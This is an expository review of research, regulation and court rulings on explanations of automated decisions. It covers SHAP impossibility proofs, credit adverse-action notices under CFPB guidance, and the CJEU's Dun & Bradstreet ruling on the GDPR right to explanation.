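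Other positive results depended on which cases the researchers tested. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found this improvement, but its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct. That makes p equal to 1 in the formula above, so no losses from wrong advice could offset the gain from following the model more often. The researchers acknowledged that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

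The imaging review describes a randomised experiment in which 118 people saw counterfactual explanations, LIME or a third method. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and none of the three measures shows whether people would reject a wrong diagnosis.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measured how well people understood a model and how well they thought they did. The explanation interfaces it tested increased over-reliance, which the researchers attributed partly to people's greater trust and sense of understanding. People who knew more about the features the model used made better decisions with its help. This is a correlation, and those people may have been better at the task anyway, but it suggests that testing what people have learned from an explanation is a better way to judge it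 than asking their opinion of it.

### Fewer appeals against court rulings

Most of these experiments concern people who use a model's advice. People on the receiving end of a decision have a different task, because they must decide whether to accept it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. A press release of 10 November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

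| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The release presents these results as a way to strengthen trust in the courts. A drop in appeals is a benefit when the rulings are right, because losing parties avoid the cost and delay of a hopeless case and judges have more time for other people. But if a ruling is wrong and the losing party doesn't appeal, a mistake that an appeal might have corrected will stand.

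Suppose courts rule against 1,000 people and are wrong about 100 of them. Suppose also that explanations cut the share who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether or not the ruling is right. The courts then hear 90 fewer appeals against sound rulings, but 10 more people with a good case don't appeal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong ruling does, which is far greater for a prison sentence than for a parking fine. A better explanation would reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase appeals against mistaken ones, by helping people see what had gone wrong.

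The reported figures do not separate sound rulings from mistaken ones, so they can't show whether the explanations helped people tell the two apart. They also measure what people said they would do in an imagined case, and someone facing a real penalty might appeal regardless of the explanation.

The researchers attributed 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected. If people trust the court because it took the trouble to explain itself, an unfaithful explanation might reassure them just as well. The researchers did not report testing this, though it would be easy to do by giving some participants a false but plausible explanation.

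*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. An explanation that makes someone feel respected may serve her dignity but make her less likely to contest the ruling, even if it is wrong. A drop in appeals is therefore not a measure of a good explanation, although a court or bank that wants fewer complaints has an incentive to treat it as one.

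### What lawyers made of the explanations

Someone who wants to contest a decision may take the explanation to a lawyer. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants with a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and the researchers interviewed six.

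The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method satisfied the GDPR, and their views on compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would let the applicant exercise her rights. Nine hand-picked experts can't represent the profession, but they knew the law and were interested in AI. A refused applicant would probably find the same explanations harder to use.

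## Proofs of what explanations cannot show, 2022–2026

From 2022, researchers began to prove that explanations often lacked the information people wanted from them. Better training or clearer displays might have helped the lawyers, doctors and online workers in the earlier experiments, but could not have supplied information the explanations did not contain.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

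Suppose SHAP gives a refused applicant's card use a value of zero. She would naturally conclude that using less of her card limit would make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this does not follow. Their proof covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, introduced earlier: the attributions add up to the person's output minus a comparison group's average.
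- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and the common, interventional version of SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity. If a model has only one feature, completeness leaves only one possible attribution, which is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. By linearity, each feature's attribution in an additive model is likewise that feature's contribution to the applicant's output minus its average contribution. The attribution therefore depends partly on the model's outputs for people who are nothing like the applicant.

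The table shows three models that use only card use, in a population where the five levels are equally common:

| Share of card limit used | 10% | 40% | 50% (the applicant) | 60% | 90% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Her SHAP value is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 under all three models. If she cut her card use to 40%, model A would raise her score, model B would leave it unchanged and model C would lower it.

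Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always construct such models. They start with any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, then extend the model outside her neighbourhood with a straight line, choosing its slope so that the average gives that attribution. This requires a class of models that includes such shapes, as neural networks of reasonable size do, and a comparison group that includes some people outside the neighbourhood.

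In this sense, SHAP may do no better than guessing. Suppose the applicant has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether less card use would help. Models A and C give her the same attribution, so the rule must give the same probability of a "yes" for both. If that probability is 70%, she is right 70% of the time for model A and 30% of the time for model C. The two figures always add up to 100%, as they would if she ignored the attribution and guessed at random.

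The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models might not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One calculation used models of the form ax² − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, the output is rising if a is above 0.5, but with the comparison group they chose, SHAP is positive only if a is above some number greater than 2. The SHAP value has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these models.

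They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. They found the correct answers by moving the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but not all, and no method did well on images.

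A more reliable approach is to run the model again. If the applicant wants to know what 40% card use would do, one query answers her question. Checking whether any change within a range would matter takes more queries. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries will detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five queries would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features changing together would require roughly 20,000 queries.

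### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues used a test that also covers explanations other than attributions. Suppose the applicant knows something about the model in advance, such as that it is a decision tree, which leaves a set of possible models. Her own result rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The researchers call the explanation informative if the remaining models form a less complex set than before.

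They measure the complexity of a set by how well its members can fit random noise. Pick n people at random and toss a coin for each to assign a label σ of +1 or −1. Then find the model f in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and average the result over many repetitions:

Rademacher complexity = average of [max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)]

If outputs range from −1 to 1, a set of models flexible enough to fit any labels scores 1. A set containing a single model scores 0, because a fixed model matches random labels only by chance. Counting the models would not measure flexibility, since an explanation can rule out infinitely many models and leave the remaining set just as flexible. For example, a zero gradient rules out only the decision trees that split exactly at the applicant's values.

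An explanation can be faithful without being informative. If a bank explains a score of 60 by repeating that the score was 60, it has described its model correctly and told the applicant nothing new.

Suppose instead that the bank tells her that she scored 60, that the pass mark is 65, and that the score currently rises by 2 points per extra £1,000 of income. She calculates that £3,000 more would bring her to 66. Here are two models that fit what she knows, where d is her extra income in thousands of pounds:

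- Model A: 60 + 2d
- Model B: 60 + 2d − 4d²

Both models give her a score of 60 and a slope of 2 at her present income, but their scores differ at every other income. With £1,000 more, she would score 62 under model A and 58 under model B. With £3,000 more, the scores would be 66 and 30, respectively.

She could rule out model B if she knew that the slope changes slowly. If it changes by at most β for each extra £1,000, her score after an increase of d thousand pounds will be within βd²/2 points of the straight line. With β = 0.1, an extra £3,000 would take her to 66, give or take 0.45, so she would pass. Model B has a β of 8, which makes the margin 36 points.

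Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative if the recipient knows only that the model is smooth. They also prove that knowing a limit on the gradient's size doesn't help unless the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Alternatively, a bank could attach a guarantee to its explanation, stating how much the gradient could vary within a given distance of a customer's income.

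They obtain similar results for three other kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the applicant, such as "the model refuses 95% of people with less than a year in their job and two missed payments".

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | All smooth functions | Functions with limited slopes that change slowly |
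| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Decision trees of any depth, all smooth functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | | Decision trees of any depth, all smooth functions |

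An anchor without exceptions and a guaranteed nearest counterfactual are informative because each describes a whole region. Everyone the anchor's rule covers gets the same decision as the applicant, and so does everyone closer to her than the counterfactual. Practical software does not guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's outputs across the population. But with ten features it produces only ten numbers, which depend on 1,023 unknown averages. A very flexible model can therefore match all ten numbers and still produce almost any output for other people.

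The problem also arises with simple models if features always occur together. In the town described earlier, where a steady income and a clean payment record always go together, a model that uses only missed payments and a model that uses only income make the same decision about every resident. For a refused resident, interventional SHAP attributes the refusal only to missed payments under the first model and only to income under the second. Both explanations are faithful, but they differ entirely because of how the models would treat combinations of income and payment record that no resident has.

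Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations of this kind unless the developer also shows that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. That is too strong for counterfactuals. Their measure does not count a single approved combination of inputs, because a random person is very unlikely to match it exactly. But if a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it would have approved her at £45,000, she knows that the same model will approve her at £45,000 if nothing else changes. That may be all she needs for recourse, even though she learns nothing about £44,000 or about anyone else.

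### Showing that a decision was wrong

A true counterfactual is less useful to someone who thinks the bank made a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally distinguishes seeking recourse from contesting a decision. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and wants to change both that fact and the decision. An applicant who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid, and wants the decision to match the facts.

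A refusal is judged here by the bank's own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and since it can't see the future, it approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a cut-off. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because her true data put her above the cut-off and the bank placed her below it. Either finding would be a reason to reverse the decision, but finding that the model makes a mistake about a similar applicant would not be enough, since most models do.

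Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations establish only this weaker finding. They trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on the German Credit data and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. This applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the model would have approved a loan of 1,382. If two requests this similar deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval, in which case the bank should refuse both.

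The proof uses a constructed model that doubles low probabilities. An applicant with a true 20% chance of repaying gets an estimate of 40%, so the model correctly refuses her at a cut-off of 50%. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52%, and the model wrongly approves him. Her counterfactual explanation reveals a real error in the model, but correcting it would not get her a loan.

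An anchor that contradicts a sound reason for approval can show that the model decided wrongly on some similar applicant, but not which one. LIME can show even less. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, suggesting that asking for more made approval more likely. If common sense is right that it shouldn't, and LIME fits the model closely enough, then the model's probabilities are wrong for some similar applicants, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Common sense can also be mistaken. For example, a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise similar.

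Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data and overlooked facts.

A bank that repeats its training process with different arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, gets many models that perform about equally well. Suppose 30 out of 100 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so the process has at least a 30% chance of producing a model that gets her case wrong. This is strong evidence that luck played a part in her refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since most of the models would also refuse her. The case for reversal is strongest when the models are split about evenly.

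Equally good models can also refuse the same applicant for different reasons. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely correlated. If the model is trained 20 times, SHAP can rank income higher in about half the runs and the ratio higher in the rest. They give a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each such model, stay the same across all of them and still put one feature above the other. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the features are equally important. But a bank uses one particular model to refuse an applicant, and a tie may misdescribe that model. A reason that changes after retraining can still be the true reason for the earlier model's decision.

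Wrong data are a simpler ground for reversal. If the applicant can prove that a figure in her file is wrong, and the bank's own model approves her with the correct figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its model. To make this case, she needs to see her data and have the model run again.

Overlooked facts are facts the model never considered, such as the dated drafts of a student whom software has accused of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. In practice, a bank has no model that can weigh arbitrary new evidence, so an applicant has to persuade a person.

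All of this costs money, and access to the model may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions could become meaningless, and that a company that cannot provide the evidence should perhaps not automate the decision.

Huang and Grote are somewhat more favourable to counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn a decision. The German applicant's counterfactual could meet that standard by giving a reviewer good reason to look at the case again.

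They also discuss discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. A candidate may have grounds for a challenge if an employer's model would have given him an interview had he been white but otherwise identical, even if the model predicts job performance well. But testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of protected characteristics.

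The two papers agree about wrong data. If a bank's records overstate a mortgage applicant's debt-to-income ratio, a counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. Huang and Grote would therefore show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

Both papers also propose letting people run the model on inputs they choose. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They would also provide case workers to help people choose what to test. A few queries are enough to test a particular suspicion, such as a wrong card balance, but Bilodeau and colleagues' search of ten features would take 20,000.

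### How far the proofs reach

The proofs about attributions and informativeness depend on which models the recipient can rule out, as well as on the model itself. Suppose a bank scores applicants with a weighted sum. An applicant who knows this can work out the entire formula from her score and the gradient. An applicant who knows only that the model is smooth can't use the same numbers to predict how £3,000 more income would change her score. A bank with a simple model therefore needs to disclose what kind of simple model it is.

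SHAP can be uninformative even when the applicant knows the model is additive. For such models, it gives the exact height of each feature's curve at her position, but it doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls from there. Each of the three card-use models could be one curve in an additive model. If the lender guaranteed that more card use never raises the score, she could rule out model C, but she still couldn't tell whether cutting her use to 40% would help. The lender could solve this by showing her the curve.

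A traditional scorecard avoids these problems if the lender discloses the points and the pass mark. It is less clear whether machine-learning credit models do. A model that adds up several hundred shallow trees is not arbitrarily complex, so the negative results for trees of unlimited depth do not strictly apply to it. But the positive results show only that an explanation reveals something about the model. SHAP counts as informative both for a tree of depth 3, which has at most 8 endpoints, and for a tree of depth 16, which can have 65,536. Günther and colleagues leave open how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

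The German example shows how much can depend on a poor choice of model. The tree that refused 1,344 and approved 1,382 had a depth of 16 and classified about 68% of test cases correctly. A tree limited to depth 3 classified about 73% correctly, and approving everyone would have been correct in about 70% of cases. A competent bank would not use the deeper tree, so its erratic behaviour is weak evidence about real lenders. The shallow tree's success is also weak evidence that simple models are good enough for lenders, because the test had only 200 applicants and lenders may have far more data.

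## Machine-learning credit models under American law, 2019–2026

American lenders use far more data than those German tests did. A credit bureau can supply hundreds of facts about an applicant, and a machine-learning model can use all of them, including in combinations that nobody would think to put in a scorecard. A lender that switches to such a model must still accurately name its principal reasons for each refusal.

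Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that lenders hesitated to adopt machine-learning credit models, or adopted them in limited forms, partly because they were unsure whether they could comply with the law. Zest AI, which sells credit models and tools to explain them, wrote in *Fair Lending & Compliance* that questions about explainability and fairness had "made lenders hesitate to adopt ML underwriting models at scale". By 2024, the company claimed in *So, you’ve made a credit decision… Can you explain it?* that "lenders of all sizes have embraced machine learning".

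The duty to send notices therefore probably slowed the spread of black-box models in lending, while giving lenders that did adopt them a reason to buy explanation software. Vendors marketed their products to meet that need. Stratyfy, another software company, told Blattner and Spiess that it offers "the level of understanding and control that regulated institutions require". Experian's *Fair Lending and Machine Learning Models* calls transparency "crucial for building trust with consumers and regulators". This is better evidence that the law created demand for explanations than the evidence from the GDPR's early years, because lenders use these explanations in the letters they send to refused applicants. But most of it comes from sellers, and none of these statements shows that the explanations are accurate.

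### From a model to four reasons

To prepare its notice, a lender with a complex model first uses software to estimate which inputs most raised the applicant's predicted risk relative to a baseline, such as the average approved applicant. The lender then translates those inputs into reason codes and adds any reason from outside the model, such as a rule against lending to anyone with a bankruptcy.

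Lenders also make choices when they translate SHAP values into the reasons listed on a notice. Suppose SHAP attributes 3 percentage points of an applicant's predicted risk to her card balances, 2 points each to mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and 1 point to recent credit inquiries. A list of the top four inputs would name her card balances and then her late mortgage payments three times. If the lender groups the late payments, they come first with 6 points, leaving room for the inquiries. Lenders often group inputs like this, even with older models. Blattner and Spiess ask how much information remains when a lender compresses 100 or 10,000 inputs into four reason codes.

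Some developers instead restrict the model to be monotonic, meaning that the predicted risk can only move in one direction as an input rises. A lender can then guarantee that a higher card balance never lowers an applicant's predicted risk. One company in Blattner and Spiess's study constrained 187 of its model's 192 inputs in this way. The constraint makes a model easier to describe, but it does not remove joint effects. For example, the earlier rule that required both a steady income and no missed payments is monotonic, even though the effect of each input depends on the other.

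### Testing the tools on American credit files

Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, then both at Stanford, ran their study with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre. FinRegLab (2022) released the first results in April 2022, and an updated version followed in July 2023. The study used a credit bureau's records of a representative sample of Americans between 2009 and 2017. Seven companies took part, including Zest AI, Stratyfy and Fiddler.

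The researchers trained two simple models on 44 inputs and two complex ones on all 652. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. This was 0.820 for a logistic regression and 0.871 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Four of the companies also built six models, which scored between 0.844 and 0.871. One of these used only 20 inputs and a method meant to make it easier to interpret. Like the other five, it beat the logistic regression, and it was at most 0.027 behind XGBoost. This gives Rudin's argument some support, but the company kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot judge how easy the model was to interpret.

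For the main test, the researchers took 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name four inputs behind each refusal. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers used two indirect tests of faithfulness:

- They looked for the person most similar to the refused applicant on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would accept that person. If the four inputs account for the refusal, it usually should not.
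- They changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded how far her predicted risk fell. They compared this with the effect of changing four random inputs, or four inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

The averages for the complex models were as follows:

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar people the model would accept | Refused applicants who passed after the changes |
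| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest SHAP values that raised the risk (four tools) | 4% | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The four SHAP tools in the table also beat the closely correlated inputs on every model. LIME did so only 56% of the time, and changing the inputs it named raised the predicted risk slightly on average. The weaker tools did much better on the simple models, so a lender that tests its software on one could easily miss the problem.

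Two more SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their values and ignored the signs. A large negative value means an input lowered the applicant's predicted risk, so such a tool can list something in her favour as a reason for refusing her. The worse of these two tools picked inputs on which 24% of similar people would have been accepted. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the signs, but this does not fully explain LIME's results. The figure for even the best LIME tool was 20%, compared with 6% for the worst SHAP tool that used the signs.

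These results are more favourable to SHAP than Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments tested whether SHAP could predict the effect of small changes. Here the tools only had to name inputs, which is all an American notice has to do. For this limited purpose, the study is good evidence that some SHAP tools pick out inputs that matter.

The study is weaker evidence about the notices themselves. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so the study could not test the translation into reason codes. The models were also less refined than those lenders use. The named inputs did better than random ones, but that does not show they were the most important.

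### Whether the same applicant gets the same reasons

Blattner and Spiess also compared the inputs that different tools identified for the same applicant. The tools that did well on the tests of faithfulness largely agreed, especially after the researchers grouped related inputs such as the three kinds of late mortgage payment. They agreed much less with the tools that did badly. But all the best tools used the same method of ranking inputs by SHAP values, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they were right.

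Agreement between tools also does not show that any one tool will give the same answer each time. In Hwang and colleagues' 2026 tests, SHAP sometimes gave different answers when repeated. A lender can prevent this by always using the same comparison sample, but that does not ensure the answer is correct.

Even the best explanations did little to help applicants get a loan. A complex model would have approved only 15% of the refused applicants if the four inputs named by the most successful tool had been changed. Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find changes that each applicant could make within a year. For complex models, the suggestions often failed unless they included many changes or impractically large ones, because each input has only a small effect.

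### From encouragement to a warning

The CFPB at first encouraged lenders to try these methods. In July 2020, its *Innovation spotlight* described the notice rules as flexible enough for artificial intelligence, because they do not require a lender to explain why a factor mattered or to use a particular list of reasons. The agency had already issued a no-action letter, which offers reassurance about enforcement, to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning in credit decisions. The CFPB expected better explanation tools to emerge, but their accuracy was among the questions it still wanted to explore. It also noted that the official examples of how to choose reasons dated from 1982.

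The CFPB took a firmer position in May 2022 with *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions based on complex algorithms* (CFPB, 2022), a guidance document also known as Circular 2022-03. Under the circular, a lender could not excuse an inaccurate notice by saying that its model was too complicated to understand, and it could not use a model that prevented it from giving accurate reasons. Rohit Chopra, the agency's director, said in the CFPB's press release (2022) that the right to an explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". The agency later added a warning to its 2020 post that the post's description of the law was incomplete.

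The circular stated in an endnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which might be impossible for less interpretable models. This went further than anything in the European authorities' 2018 guidelines. But the endnote specified no test, and since such tests can conflict, a lender could have picked one that its notices would pass.

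The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, addressed how lenders translate a model's decisions into reason codes. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. These examples limit how broadly a lender can group inputs. An applicant given "late mortgage payments" as a reason still knows what to check, whereas "purchasing history" could refer to almost anything she has bought.

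CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes car lenders that had not validated whether their methods of choosing reasons produced accurate ones. Their models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. Examiners told the lenders to test their methods, and the lenders changed their policies and sent in reports on their testing, which the agency was still reviewing. The findings cover only some of the lenders examined, so they do not show how common the problem was.

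The same examiners also tested credit card lenders' models directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. They found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, and for most of the models they reviewed, they identified alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. An individual applicant's notice could not have revealed either the disparities or the alternatives.

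### The withdrawal and what remains

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency wrote that it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it planned to limit its enforcement to what statutes require. It gave these reasons for all the documents together, so the notice does not show that the agency had come to think either circular was wrong. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still listed as withdrawn in April 2026 in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

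The withdrawal of the circulars did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the notice rules in Regulation B, because the circulars had only interpreted existing duties. Lenders must still give specific, principal reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender used. A lender that sends false reasons because its SHAP software is wrong can still break the law, and applicants can still sue.

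Lenders are no longer explicitly instructed to validate post-hoc explanation methods, and the CFPB is much less likely to check. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and bank regulators also have enforcement powers. Applicants can rarely tell when a plausible reason is false, so in practice meeting the accuracy requirement now depends more on lenders' own testing, and a lender that does no testing cannot know whether it complies.

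Other parts of American lending law were still in dispute in late 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued the CFPB in October for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

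### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, puts more weight on the applicant's data. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. The law applies to refusals of new accounts as well as loans. The state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that define loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

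A full list of the data could expose the worst kind of unfaithful explanation. If a bank cites an applicant's income as a reason for denying credit and income is not on the list, she knows the model cannot have used it directly. She can also spot a wrong card balance that was not in the bank's letter, the kind of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough to reverse a decision. But the list does not show which items mattered, and for a model with a thousand inputs it would be very long. The right to correct data also does not help her test whether an explanation is accurate.

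California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. On request, a business must explain the system's logic well enough for the person to understand how it used their data to produce its result. This duty is closer to the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" than to an American adverse action notice, but it applies more clearly than the GDPR's wording to the individual result. The rules do not prescribe a test of whether a post-hoc explanation matches the model. Many refused borrowers will not benefit, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already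 cover.

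## European court rulings on the right to explanation, 2023–2026

The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" doesn't specify which company owes the information when a bank relies on a score from another company. It also leaves unclear whether the person scored can learn the reasons for her own result or only how the system works in general. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered both questions in cases about credit scoring.

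SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sells scores to banks and shops but doesn't lend money itself. A bank that refused a customer could point to her score, and SCHUFA could reply that the bank had made the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that argument in 2014, but the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a third party draws strongly on in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall on the bank, even though only the bureau had the explanation. PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023), published the same day, summarised the ruling as also making this kind of scoring lawful only under certain conditions.

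In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on another way of avoiding the rules, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber argued that its staff were involved in closing drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that for some of these closures the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so they were automated decisions that Uber had to explain. After these rulings, companies could no longer count on nominal human involvement to avoid the rules, a loophole that Wachter and colleagues had described.

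### A contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau appealed, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the bureau had arrived at the score.

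The ruling was final, but the bureau sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it thought the bureau had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau owed her. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data that the bureau had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
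- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the bureau had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

With these, CK could have recalculated her own score. That alone would not prove that the formula was genuine, because many false formulas can produce one correct number. So the expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. A false formula is much less likely to reproduce a whole year of scores, although anyone checking it would also need the data behind those scores.

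The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling the operator relied on had found her not creditworthy enough for a €10 monthly bill.

In an invented example, a bureau tells a customer that it rated her age, address and sex at 80, 85 and 90 out of 100 and weighted them equally, for a score of 85. If the phone company received a score of 30, different weights alone can't explain the contradiction, because every weighted average of those ratings lies between 80 and 90. The bureau must have used other ratings, other data or another procedure. The customer can't discover this if she sees only the 85.

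### What a company must explain

The Court of Justice began by comparing the wording of Article 15 in different languages. The equivalents of "meaningful" stress usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish. The English and German words can refer to both how intelligible and how valuable the information is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", it noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles".

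The Court held that someone subject to an automated decision can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain a specific result, in a concise and easily understood form. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision, as Article 22 allows them to, unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. Wachter and colleagues had considered this reading of Article 15 plausible but unlikely.

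The Court also commented on several answers that a company might give:

| What the company provides | The Court's view |
| --- | --- |
| A complex formula, such as an algorithm | Not enough on its own |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible |
| An account from which the person can understand which of her data the company used | Required, however complex the processing |
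| How far different data would have changed the result | A national court could find this sufficiently transparent and intelligible |
| A copy of her data, so that she can check it | Required, but under another part of Article 15 |

The fourth row describes a counterfactual explanation. This suggestion fits poorly with the Court's account of what the right is for because, as Huang and Grote argue, counterfactuals are better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision.

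Even a counterfactual that CK couldn't use to qualify next time could have given her strong evidence of discrimination, for example if the bureau had told her that a man with otherwise the same data would have got the contract. But the Court did not say who chooses which data to vary, and a bureau that makes the choice has little reason to start with the applicant's sex.

### Whether the explanation has to be true

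The words "actually applied" legally require the explanation to be true, so a company that clearly explains a procedure it did not use has not complied. American law requires similar accuracy in the reasons lenders give.

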